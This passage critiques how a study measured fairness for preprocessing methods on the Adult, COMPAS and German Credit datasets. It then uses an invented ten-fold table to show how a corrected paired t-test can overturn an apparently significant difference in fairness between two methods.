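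Oldfield and colleagues' main results table compares all four methods on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, but it measures the fairness of the processed data before any classifier is trained on it. Reweighing has an impact ratio of 1.000 on all three datasets because its formula guarantees that. Disparate impact removal leaves Adult's ratio at 0.360 because it edits features, while the ratio uses only labels. Bellamy and colleagues had left the method out of a similar chart for this reason, but Oldfield and colleagues conclude that it is insufficient by itself.

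The table shows that learned fair representations gave all 1,000 people in German Credit the favourable label. The method kept only 161 of 2,795 favourable labels on COMPAS and 4,664 of 11,687 on Adult. The text overstates these losses when it says the method often removes every favourable label on Adult and COMPAS, but it is right that the method risks collapsing towards a single label for everyone.

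The paper reports classifier results only for reweighing on Adult, using logistic regression and thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. Most gaps shrank, and balanced accuracy stayed similar. A 15% test set contains about 265 high-earning women, so their true positive rate has a standard error of up to 0.03, and small differences between thresholds may be noise. The paper reports no results for Bank Marketing, so it can't be used to rank the methods on that dataset.

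### An apparent winner in ten folds

A comparison that passes most of the checks can still mislead if the analysis treats the folds as independent. The table shows invented gaps in true positive rate for two methods tested on the same ten folds.

| Fold | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
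| Method B | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| A minus B | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Both methods have a standard deviation of about 0.036 across folds. Dividing by the square root of ten gives standard errors of 0.011 and 0.012, so error bars of one standard error around the averages do not overlap. The difference is also significant in an ordinary t-test, and a paper might well report that method B is fairer.

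The paired differences average 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.047. Without the correction, the standard error of that average is 0.015. The average is 2.7 times its standard error, which exceeds the 2.26 that a t-test with ten folds requires at the 5% level. Method B's lead is therefore still significant when the comparison is paired but not corrected.

The corrected standard error is

$$0.047 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{9}} \approx 0.021$$

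The average difference is now 1.9 times its standard error, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.09. Method B may still be fairer, but these ten folds are not enough evidence to conclude that it is. If the average difference and the standard deviation stayed the same, repeating the cross-validation ten times with new folds would lower the corrected standard error to about 0.016, and method B's lead would be significant.
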